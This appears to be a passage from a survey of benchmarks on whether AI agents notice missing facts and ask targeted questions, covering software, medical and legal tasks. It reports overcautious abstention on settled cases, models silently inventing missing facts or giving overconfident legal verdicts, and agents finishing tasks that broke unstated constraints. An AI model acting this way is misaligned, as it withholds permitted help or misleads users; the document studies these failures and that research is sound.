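*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes this check directly. It has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, each with three to five "blockers", or gaps that prevent a correct solution. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without knowing how short a stop must be to count as quick.

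The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one, the agent gets the missing information; otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The benchmark calculates precision (the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker), recall (the share of blockers that its questions resolve) and their F1 score, called Ask-F1.

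An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is therefore 14.5%. An agent that never asks gets no credit. The next table gives the results in percent. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and tasks | Passed with all facts given | Passed when able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
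| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
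| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

The two GPT models asked fairly well-aimed questions but left most of the blockers unresolved. On the database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved far more but also asked many questions that addressed no blocker. These agents are a few releases old, so current ones may do better. The pattern is still informative because the same models passed most of the tasks when they had all the facts.

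Many of the gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. For example, the agent has to search the database to learn that it doesn't define "quick". When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. In a logic puzzle or a word problem, by contrast, the prompt already contains everything the model needs to find the gap.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward that depends on what each question is about. A question adds 0.3 if it targets a blocker and subtracts 0.1 if it is irrelevant or asks again about something already resolved. At the end, the share of blockers the model found is added to its reward. This still encourages speculative questions. With four blockers, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new one. Even so, precision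 improved along with recall. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which is some evidence that it learned more than what to ask about databases.

Ask-F1 comes closer than the other agent scores to measuring whether a model can identify what is missing. But it mixes missing facts with ambiguities and contradictions. It also depends on the list of blockers being complete, since a sensible question about anything else counts as irrelevant. Every task has at least three blockers, so no agent has to recognize a task that needs no questions.

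### Simulated users who answer only some questions

LHAW is a less direct test of targeting. Pu and colleagues used a language model to find removable details in tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering tool use (MCP-Atlas), office work (TheAgentCompany) and code repair (SWE-Bench Pro). Each detail concerns the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. Deleting one or two details from each task gave 285 variants.

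The researchers then ran agents on the variants to find out how much each deletion mattered. Agents failed every attempt on some variants, had mixed results on others, and reliably worked out the missing detail on the rest, which were called "benign". They discarded deletions that created a different task, such as changing "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users".

A simulated user answers questions about the deleted details and tells the agent to use its judgment about anything else. The next table shows results for the 100 tool-use variants. The first three columns give the percentage of tasks the model completed in at least one of three attempts.

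| Model | Original task | Details missing | Missing, but able to ask | Attempts with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

Most of the models recovered more than half of their lost performance by asking questions. Since an irrelevant question gets no useful answer, many of their questions must have reached the deleted details. But the main score measures task success, not how many questions missed those details. A separate LLM judge found poor targeting in 35% to 47% of the attempts that included a question, depending on the model. The most common fault it found was packing several questions into one, which can reach the missing detail simply by asking about many things.

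Deng and colleagues used a similarly strict simulated user to train a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The reward is the change in the average log-probability, per token, that the model assigns to a text of the user's true goal:

R = (1/L) [log P(goal | x, Q, A) − log P(goal | x)],

where L is the length of the goal in tokens. If the question is vague, the user reveals nothing and the model has little reason to think the true goal more likely. If the model asks nothing, the reward is 0. The reward therefore does check the question, through its effect on what the model believes.

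This raised task success by an average of 3.7% across five agents, compared with asking no questions, and added 0.3 steps per task. In a smaller comparison, the researchers instead trained the model with an LLM judge that rewarded questions for their quality. On shop tasks like those in the training data, both methods raised success from 16.5% to 18.3%. On airline tasks, which the model had not trained on, success rose from 14.3% to 17.3% with the information-gain reward but fell to 8.0% with the judge. There were only 50 airline tasks, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, but they suggest that an LLM judge can rate questions highly even when they don't help the agent.

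### Scores that accept any question

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts requests for clarification but does not compare them with the removed information. The benchmark has 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six variants in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. Huang, Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages an agent's tools and what the model sees), totaling 20,160 runs.

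Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked for task-relevant information, they replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result on the complete version. A question about a minor detail therefore gets the same estimated benefit as one about the removed fact. The table gives the results for missing information, in percent. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task and obeys its constraints.

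| Missing | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

In the last row, without the constraints, the agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished task broke a rule. The estimated gain of only 3.2 points implies that the agents asked in roughly 4% of these runs, assuming that the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty. A missing prohibition is harder to notice than a missing goal because the agent can still carry out the task without it. Failing an agent for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned is a little harsh, but the missing premise in these cases is that the agent has permission to proceed, and users would very much like it to check that.

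How often the agents asked also depended on the harness, so an ask rate is not a fixed trait of a model. The average rate was 26.6% with NullClaw and between 8.5% and 10.7% with the other three harnesses.

*AgentAbstain* includes tasks with a missing parameter and pairs each with a complete version. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the complete task and holds back on the incomplete one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. On the pairs with a missing parameter, 17 models scored between 34.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 69.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with an average of about 51%. The pairing is a good control for needless caution, and HiL-Bench has no such control. But a refusal counts as holding back, so the score doesn't measure how often agents asked for the missing parameter.

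Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, seldom ask clarifying questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 176 cases in which researchers had to rewrite a question for such an agent to add something they had left out. The additions mostly concerned the scope of the question, a technical term, or the kind of answer wanted. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks and classified how three agents responded.

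When all removable information was taken out of the questions, GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%. In most cases, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their reports' scores for covering what the original question called for fell by 26% to 65%, but the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before. One original question was about using a nebulized drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the report shifted toward bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

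The classification records that an agent asked a question, but not what it asked about. It is also debatable whether these agents should always have asked. A user could legitimately ask about the drug in general, and the agent cannot know that this user had tonsillectomies in mind. LHAW would probably have discarded some of these cases as new tasks.

### When to ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent gets it. They took 84 of the LHAW variants, prevented the agents from asking questions, and supplied the missing information at set points in each run. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts, for two kinds of missing information on two of the benchmarks.

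| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Tool use, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Code repair, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Code repair, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run, while an answer about an input remains useful until about halfway. The tool-use results support the conclusion about goals, but they don't very clearly support the one about inputs, because the benefit of an answer about an input had already shrunk to three points by 30% of the run. In code repair, even a very late answer about the goal was much better than none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations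 of task and model, and some scores are higher with a late answer than with the full information from the start. The safest reading is that earlier answers are usually better, and that how much a delay hurts depends on whether the agent can redo its work.

The agent received the information whether or not it would have asked for it, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents ask about the right thing. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 office-work sessions in which three agents could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The simulated user replied with the missing information, so these rates don't show whether the questions were about the right thing.

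In LHAW, the same models asked clarifying questions in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts on tasks from the same office benchmark. The two studies selected different tasks and gave different instructions, and these differences evidently changed the rates a great deal.

### Stating assumptions alongside the work

An agent can also fill the gap itself and tell the user how. For Ravi's ticket, it could book the 9:10 and add, "I assumed that the meeting starts at 10:30." Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, developed this approach for programming in July. In Wu's definition, an implicit assumption of a request and the code written for it is a proposition that meets three conditions:

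1. The request doesn't state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but lead to meaningfully different code.

In Wu's example, a user asks for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The model's code returns the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair it finds, and returns an empty list if there is none. The user specified none of this, and another programmer could reasonably have chosen differently.

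Wu counts code as meaningfully different if it behaves differently on at least one allowed input. This definition is testable, but it fits some of Wu's examples better than others. One example, choosing a fast method that uses more memory, would change the running time but not necessarily the result.

The third condition rules out many trivial assumptions, including the bridging conditional. For example, "If the user asked for this, then this code is right" doesn't describe a choice the model made. When a real assumption is wrong, the user can recognize the mistake and say which alternative they wanted.

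Wu argues that stating assumptions requires nothing from the user up front and is more precise than asking questions, because a model can report what it decided after writing the code but can only guess beforehand which details might matter. In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, the questions a model listed before coding matched the reference assumptions less closely (an F1 of 0.37) than the assumptions it listed after examining the finished code (0.59). The comparison is biased toward the second method, because GPT-4o had produced the reference list by examining finished code with the same prompt.

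The full benchmark has 180 tasks and 676 assumptions. The best combination of open models reached an F1 of 0.82 when an answer only had to be in the right category, such as error handling. The score fell to 0.66 when the answer also had to describe the same decision as the reference. For example, saying that the request leaves something open about errors would meet the first standard, but the second would require saying that the code returns an empty list when it finds no pair. The stricter score is approximate because it relies on a measure of sentence similarity that agreed with human judgments on 24 of 30 pairs.

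A list of assumptions helps only if the user reads it and the work is easy to change. The tasks had an average of 3.8 assumptions for programs of about 11 lines, and a large program could have hundreds. Wen and colleagues found that research agents that stated an assumption usually lost more of their score than agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Stating assumptions may not have caused the loss, since agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious. But the result does show that a stated assumption can still be the wrong one, and by the time the user reads it, the agent has written the whole report.

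### The case against asking

Pu and colleagues note that a question interrupts the user, holds up the work until someone replies, and can make the agent seem less competent. Their results also show that some questions are unnecessary. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts on the tool-use variants, although a fifth of the variants were benign, meaning that agents had been able to work out the missing detail. It must therefore have asked in more than four out of five attempts on the benign variants.

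Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The table shows how many questions the model asked in 300 attempts and how many percentage points being able to ask added to its score for partial progress.

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy with other tasks, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
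| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Cutting the number of questions from 266 to 186 lowered the score by only 2.3 points, but cutting it from 186 to 124 lowered the score by another 6.6. The model seems to have dropped its least useful questions first, which is the right order under the expected-value account. How many it should drop depends on the value of the user's time, which the study didn't measure.

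A sensible default is sometimes better than even a well-aimed question. If the 8:10 cost only $2 more than the 9:10, the agent could book it without knowing when Ravi's meeting starts, because the 8:10 works either way. Asking would save him $1.80 on average, less than the $3 the interruption would cost him. A benchmark that scores only questions would count this as a failure to ask, unless its designers had ruled out actions that work either way.

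Users may also be unable to answer. People who leave a technical term out of a research question often don't know it, so asking them for the term won't help. The agent might do better to search first and then offer two or three possible meanings.

Defaults are much less attractive when the agent can't undo its actions. For these cases, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, recommend different responses depending on what is missing. If a tool requires a value that the user hasn't given, the agent should ask for that value by name. When told to "give Sarah a bonus", for instance, it should ask which Sarah, how much and for what reason, because the payroll tool needs all three. They consider such specific questions more useful than "I need more information". If the agent is unsure about the current state of a system, it should run one limited check before asking anyone.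 If it lacks permission for a step with serious consequences, it should explain those consequences and ask for approval.

A tool's required fields give the agent a list of possible gaps, so naming the right one is easier than in an ordinary argument. But the list covers only what the tool's designer thought to require. The form for booking Ravi's ticket, for example, requires a train and a date but has no field for when his meeting starts.

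## Missing facts in medical and legal judgments

A doctor or lawyer could always ask for one more fact, whereas a booking form has a fixed list of fields. Patients' notes and clients' accounts are always incomplete, but most of the missing facts would not change the decision. A model that helps with these decisions has to identify the ones that could.

### When a missing fact makes no difference

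A case is determinable if the verdict is the same under every possible value of the missing items. Suppose a clinical score of 3 or more means high risk, and the notes leave out one item worth 1 point. If the known items total 2, the full score is 2 or 3, so the verdict depends on the missing item. If they total 4, the patient is at high risk either way, and if they total 1, the score stays below the threshold. In the last two cases, the known facts already entail the verdict, so no premise is missing even though a fact is.

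*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on this idea. Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest scores that the known facts allow, and T the threshold. An incomplete case is settled if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, and unsettled if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

The test uses 16 scoring systems from clinical practice. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 2 points for an earlier stroke and 1 each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and a total of 2 or more means high risk. If a 65-year-old man's notes record an earlier stroke but omit the other three conditions, his score is between 2 and 5, so he is at high risk whatever the missing facts are. If the notes also omit whether he has had a stroke, his score could be anything from 0 to 5, and his risk category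 depends on the missing facts.

A physician wrote 94 short cases, of which 32 were complete, 30 were incomplete but still had a definite answer, and 32 had no definite answer. Eight models had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Each model first had to explain the scoring systems and was then tested only on those it had explained correctly, so that ignorance of a system would not count against it.

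The researchers tried three prompts. In the plain one, they asked only for a verdict, and in the second they also told the model to think step by step. In the third, cautious prompt, they added that the model should choose "Unable to determine" if unsure, and warned that the user would go to prison over its mistakes. The models answered 93% to 100% of complete cases correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on incomplete cases for the three prompts, in that order.

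| Model | Settled cases | Unsettled cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 / 81 / 85 | 11 / 57 / 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 / 97 / 97 | 34 / 38 / 47 |
| GPT-4o | 82 / 79 / 86 | 57 / 60 / 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 / 100 / 100 | 43 / 50 / 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 / 100 / 93 | 57 / 60 / 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 / 81 / 62 | 64 / 73 / 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 / 96 / 89 | 32 / 36 / 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 / 84 / 72 | 62 / 73 / 69 |

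Deciding too early was by far the more common error. With the step-by-step prompt, the published rates imply that the models gave a verdict in 102 of 226 attempts at unsettled cases and went wrong in 21 of 214 attempts at settled ones.

GPT-5.2 made the second kind of error with a newborn's Apgar score, which is normal at 7 or above. The known items already added up to 7, and muscle tone can only add points, but the model replied that it could not determine the score because the notes did not mention muscle tone.

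Gemini 3 Pro made the first kind of mistake with a man who had acute pancreatitis. The score has eight items, and at least three abnormal ones indicate severe disease. The notes gave four normal items and left out calcium, urea, albumin and the enzyme LDH. Gemini listed all four missing tests and observed that at least three would have to be abnormal, but then ignored them and answered "Not met" because the known results were normal. A doctor could have used the first half of that answer, since no single test would settle the case but two normal results would rule out severe disease on this score.

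The benchmark gives no credit for that half, because a bare "Unable to determine" would have been fully correct.

### Reasoning over possibilities or lack of caution

Watanabe and colleagues argue that the problem lies in how the models reason, because they fill in plausible values instead of checking whether the verdict would hold under unlikely ones. The physician who reviewed the 125 wrong answers to the step-by-step prompt attributed 102 to filling in missing values and 18 to treating missing information as enough reason to abstain. Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy on settled cases tended to fall as accuracy on unsettled cases rose (a rank correlation of −0.45). Watanabe and colleagues conclude that making models more cautious reduces premature verdicts but "inevitably" increases needless abstention.

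Their own table contradicts "inevitably". With the cautious prompt instead of the plain one, all eight models did better on the unsettled cases, and six of them did no worse on the settled ones. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 43% to 67% on the unsettled cases while getting every settled case right. The correlation probably comes more from differences between models than from a trade-off within each one, and the models' errors were evidently due in part to too little caution.

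The claim about reasoning is still partly right. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 decided too early in 43% of the unsettled cases and also failed 19% of the settled ones. No single change in its willingness to abstain could fix both problems. Training a model to rule on completeness first, as Judge-Then-Solve does (its developers also tested it on medical cases), would not fix both by itself either. It would help only if the model learned that an incomplete case can have a definite answer.

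Gemini's pancreatitis answer doesn't fit either explanation well, because it considered the unfavorable possibility and dismissed it as unlikely. It seems to have judged what was probably true, while the benchmark required what had to be true. The plain and step-by-step prompts did not specify which standard to use. Doctors often leave normal findings out of their notes, so treating an unmentioned finding as normal can be sensible if the notes are otherwise complete. A more direct test would tell the models to work out the lowest and highest possible scores before answering. If they then did well, their errors would be due more to their choice of standard than to their ability to reason. Giving the cases to doctors would also help, because the study assumes that people would score 100%.

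### Asking a patient for the missing detail

The older benchmark *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) let a model ask questions about a patient. The model started with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with a multiple-choice question to answer. A second model had the full record and played the patient. In one case, the model has to choose a drug for a 40-year-old woman who has trouble sleeping, little appetite and no energy. Her growing hopelessness and weight loss, which point toward depression, appear only in the full record.

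Models never asked questions unless they were explicitly given the option. Prompting them to either ask or answer at each turn lowered accuracy by 11.3% compared with answering at once from the same few facts. Much of the difficulty was in deciding when to ask. Having the model rate its confidence repeatedly before each turn, with written reasons, improved accuracy by 22.3%, though it was still 10.3% below the result with the full record. These figures are dated, since the models were Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

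Li, Balachandran and colleagues found the quality of a medical question hard to measure, so they scored the final answer and the number of questions. *ALFA* (2025), which trained models to ask better clinical questions, used the same simulation but came closer to measuring question quality. It varied only the model that wrote the questions, while one fixed model decided when to stop asking and made the diagnosis. Any difference in accuracy should then come from the questions, although it wouldn't show which question was responsible.

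HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, has a context-seeking category. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), it evaluates whether a model detects that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. The score therefore combines noticing with asking. None of these medical results isolates how often a model asks for the particular detail that would settle the diagnosis. Researchers have tested this more directly in law.

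### How people omit the fact their claim turns on

A person without a lawyer has to guess which facts matter. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker in Colorado who quit after the employer cut the hourly rate from $35 to $25. Eligibility for unemployment benefits also depends on whether the worker objected to the new rate, which is missing from the account. The worker might well think that the size of the cut is enough to qualify.

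In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured in a controlled study how often people leave out decisive facts when they describe a legal case. Sixteen students, half of them studying law, read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each. They then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. Each case had two facts that legal experts considered decisive. The law students included 86.6% of these facts. The other students included 68.1%, although their messages were nearly as long. Students without legal training left out at least one decisive fact in 44% of their messages.

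The researchers gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. In one, the writer had signed a document to settle a quarrel with a neighbor, who then took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the writer's field. The writer didn't say whether the document gave the neighbor the cornstalks. Kimi replied that "you can absolutely sue her". The three models predicted the outcome outright in 34% to 41% of cases and explicitly called the information inadequate in only 4% to 7%. Another 27% to 35% of replies gave general advice that covered the different possibilities. This is close to a conditional answer, so the 4% to 7% figure understates how often the models allowed for missing facts.

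Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that most legal benchmarks cannot detect this problem. Someone with legal training has already selected and ordered the relevant facts, so the scores measure how well a model does with a lawyer's help, which is an upper limit on its performance. The claim that AI will widen access to justice depends on how models do without that help. If developers improve only what the benchmarks measure, people with lawyers may benefit more than people without them.

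The argument is persuasive, but the numbers behind it are weaker. Lou and Shin's own experiment added typing errors and sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions and left every fact in place. For omissions, they cite a finding that models silently assume values for missing facts 41.1% of the time. In the source, *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), that figure is closer to the opposite, a success rate for guessing what a developer wants. Yang, Shi and colleagues left requirements out of developers' prompts, such as reminding travelers about visas, and found that models still met them with at least 98% accuracy in 41.1% of cases.

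Lou and Shin also attribute accuracy drops of up to 20 points to leaving something out, whereas Yang, Shi and colleagues observed such drops when the model or prompt changed. The remaining figure, the 24% drop in abstention after reasoning training, does match AbstentionBench, though that benchmark is not specific to legal advice.

Everyday language may be less of an obstacle than missing facts. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* reports that rewriting legal test questions in calm and distressed lay language had almost no effect on at least one of the three models.

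### Naming the missing legal fact

The most direct test, *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), appeared in August. It checks whether a model recognizes that something is missing, identifies it, and avoids a premature conclusion. It has 58 legal questions and 144 versions with material facts removed, annotated by practicing attorneys, and covers six areas of law and 24 American jurisdictions.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of language models, uses a nearly identical task, also with 144 incomplete questions. In its example, a goat has injured two farmhands, and the question doesn't say which state's law applies or who owns the goat. An LLM judge gives credit if the model names a missing fact, asks about it or makes its answer depend on it. This rule is sensible because all three responses show that the model has noticed what is missing.

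Both tests use the F2 score, which weights recall more heavily than precision:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose one model mentions only the missing jurisdiction. It has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F2 is 0.56. Another model lists ten possible gaps, including both real ones. Its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1, and its F2 is also 0.56. A lawyer might accept that exchange, since overlooking the owner could be worse than eight needless questions. A worried farmhand would probably find the second answer hard to use.

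Even on this generous measure, none of the ten frontier models in *InsufficiencyBench* scored above 0.46. The median recall was 0.44, so a typical model identified fewer than half of the missing facts. Some models hedged on everything, and others made up the facts they needed without saying so. No model both handled the incomplete questions properly and answered the complete ones directly.

Afane and colleagues got much better results by giving the model a list to work from. With help from Colorado's labor department, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment claims and left critical facts out of 56% of them. Four systems with access to the statutes and official guidance correctly declined to decide only 15% of the incomplete cases on average. Detailed instructions to decline such cases raised GPT-5.2's rate from 30% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on complete cases from 85% to 68%.

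Their own method, SPEC, uses three agents. The first extracts a checklist of requirements from the guidance, the second marks which ones the facts satisfy, and the third decides which gaps could change the outcome. SPEC was right on 89% of both kinds of case. Without the third agent's review, SPEC would treat every missing fact as a reason to wait, as GPT-5.2 did with the Apgar score. When one agent both checked the facts and reviewed the gaps, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%. SPEC also reports which requirements lack support, but the study scored only whether it withheld judgment.

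### Whether the right question changes the verdict

In its main experiment, *LexPilot* tests how a model's questions in a legal consultation affect predictions of the outcome. Models read complete and incomplete versions of consultations from 432 Chinese civil cases and predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The table shows agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers prepared the dialogues for the "off-target" and "targeted" columns so that the model's questions either missed or obtained the decisive facts.

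| Model | No questions | Off-target | Free to ask | Targeted | All facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.373 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

All three models did worse with off-target questions than with no questions. The extra conversation may have distracted them or made them more confident. Either way, a benchmark that rewards any question would have given credit for dialogues that made the models do worse.

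In a separate task, the models had to ask questions, and they succeeded if at least one question in two rounds was relevant and answerable. Claude Opus 5 did best but failed in about a quarter of the consultations. LegalOne-8B, a small legal model, was better than five much larger open models at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones, but worse than most of them at asking a useful question. The logic puzzles showed the same gap between noticing that something is missing and naming it.

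### From written cases to real clients

A model that fails on a written case with a published threshold is unlikely to do better where the rule is vague. Success is harder to interpret, because the researchers usually decided in advance which missing facts matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues removed only decisive facts, so a model never had to pick out an important gap from dozens of harmless ones. Afane and colleagues told models in the detailed instructions to assume that claimants were available for work, although real adjudicators routinely check this. ClinDet-Bench includes harmless gaps, but the models it tests cannot ask about them.

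Simulated clients are also easier to interview than real ones. The one in *LexPilot* knows the relevant facts and supplies them on request. A real client may have forgotten what the document said, or be ashamed of it. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses more difficult clients. The clients in its 461 Chinese and American cases answer from their own beliefs, which are in dispute on about two-thirds of the facts. It also varies the client's manner.

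The best of 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.576 out of 1 for asking the questions that legal experts had specified, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.355. Models did worse with withdrawn or deferential clients, who most need someone else to know what to ask. The models also tended to accept the client's version of events and build a favorable analysis on it. When a client is wrong about a fact, nothing appears to be missing, so the model has to question what the client has already said.

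Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real claims contain ambiguous statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed, and they suggest testing models on actual adjudication records. Those records might also include adjudicators' follow-up requests, which would show which of the many missing facts they thought were worth asking for.

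## How to measure whether the right premise was named

A grader with a list of the facts that matter in a case still has to decide whether a model's reply names one of them. Researchers have done this by comparing words, comparing meanings with an embedding model, asking people or another language model, or running a logical proof.

### One missing premise, scored in different ways

The table scores replies to the argument "Ravi took the 9:10 train, so he missed the start of the meeting", for which the reference answer is "The 9:10 arrives after the meeting starts". Word overlap is twice the number of words the reply shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both, so identical sentences score 1. For the last column, a program adds the reply to the stated premise and checks whether the conclusion follows.

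| Reply | Quality | Word overlap | Conclusion follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| His train pulled in once everyone had begun. | Correct | 0 | Only with an extra rule |
| The 9:10 arrives before the meeting starts. | Wrong | 0.86 | No |
| If Ravi took the 9:10, he missed the start. | Uninformative | 0.38 | Yes |

Word overlap gives the correct premise a score of zero and its opposite a high score. An entailment checker needs no further information to accept the bridging conditional ("if the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true"). It accepts the correct premise only if someone also supplies the fact that people miss the start of a meeting when their train arrives after it begins. Without such background facts, an entailment check can therefore reject the correct premise while accepting a conditional that explains nothing.

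An embedding model would probably match the first reply to the reference, but sentences that differ only in "before" and "after" also tend to have similar embeddings. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) compared automatic measures with human ratings of whether simplified legal sentences kept their meaning. BERTScore, a common embedding measure, gave higher ratings than people did in 82% of cases. This may partly reflect where BERTScore's scores fall on the scale, since they had the second-highest correlation with the human ratings.

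Comparing a reply with a single reference also requires the premise to be exactly as strong as the reference. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (2022) removed one premise from a proof and tested whether a model could generate a premise logically equivalent to it. By that standard, "the 9:10 arrives at 9:40 and the meeting began at 9:30" is wrong because it contains more information than the reference.

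People are better at recognizing paraphrases of the right premise. They also agree with each other more when they grade replies against a known missing premise than when they write the premise themselves. *XYBench* (2026) tests how models respond to questions that rest on a misconception, and its human annotators agreed on whether the model had identified the misconception for 96% to 99% of replies.

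Human graders still need rules about how much a reply can leave unsaid. Under the grading rules of *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by language models, a proof may skip a step that takes little work, but it fails if it describes a step as trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious. A similar rule for Ravi's argument could accept "the arrival time" and reject "the timing".

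### Judges that fill the gap themselves

Human grading is slow, so most recent studies use an LLM judge. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with a theorem prover on models' solutions to logic problems. The judges had reference proofs. In the table's last two rows, a language model only translated each step into formulas, and the prover checked them without a reference. The figures are percentages of agreement with human graders.

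| Grader | Single steps | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 87.2 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and prover | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and prover | 98.8 | 95.2 |

In one problem, Rule 5 is that if "Operational" and "Dispensers" hold, then "Controlled" holds. A model's proof cited the two conditions and concluded "Controlled" without citing Rule 5. The prover rejected this step, but the LLM judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues think the judges supplied the missing rule themselves.

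The paper also gives an example of the opposite error. A model had shown that the patient was not infected in either of two cases, one of which had to hold, and concluded in one step that there was no infection. The prover accepted the step, but DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge rejected it, apparently because the step combined several inferences.

These are single examples, and the agreement figures don't separate the two kinds of error, so neither shows how often judges fill gaps in an answer. Gap-filling is still the more serious problem for a test of missing premises. If a model says only that "it depends on the timing", a charitable judge may think of the arrival time and credit the model with naming it.

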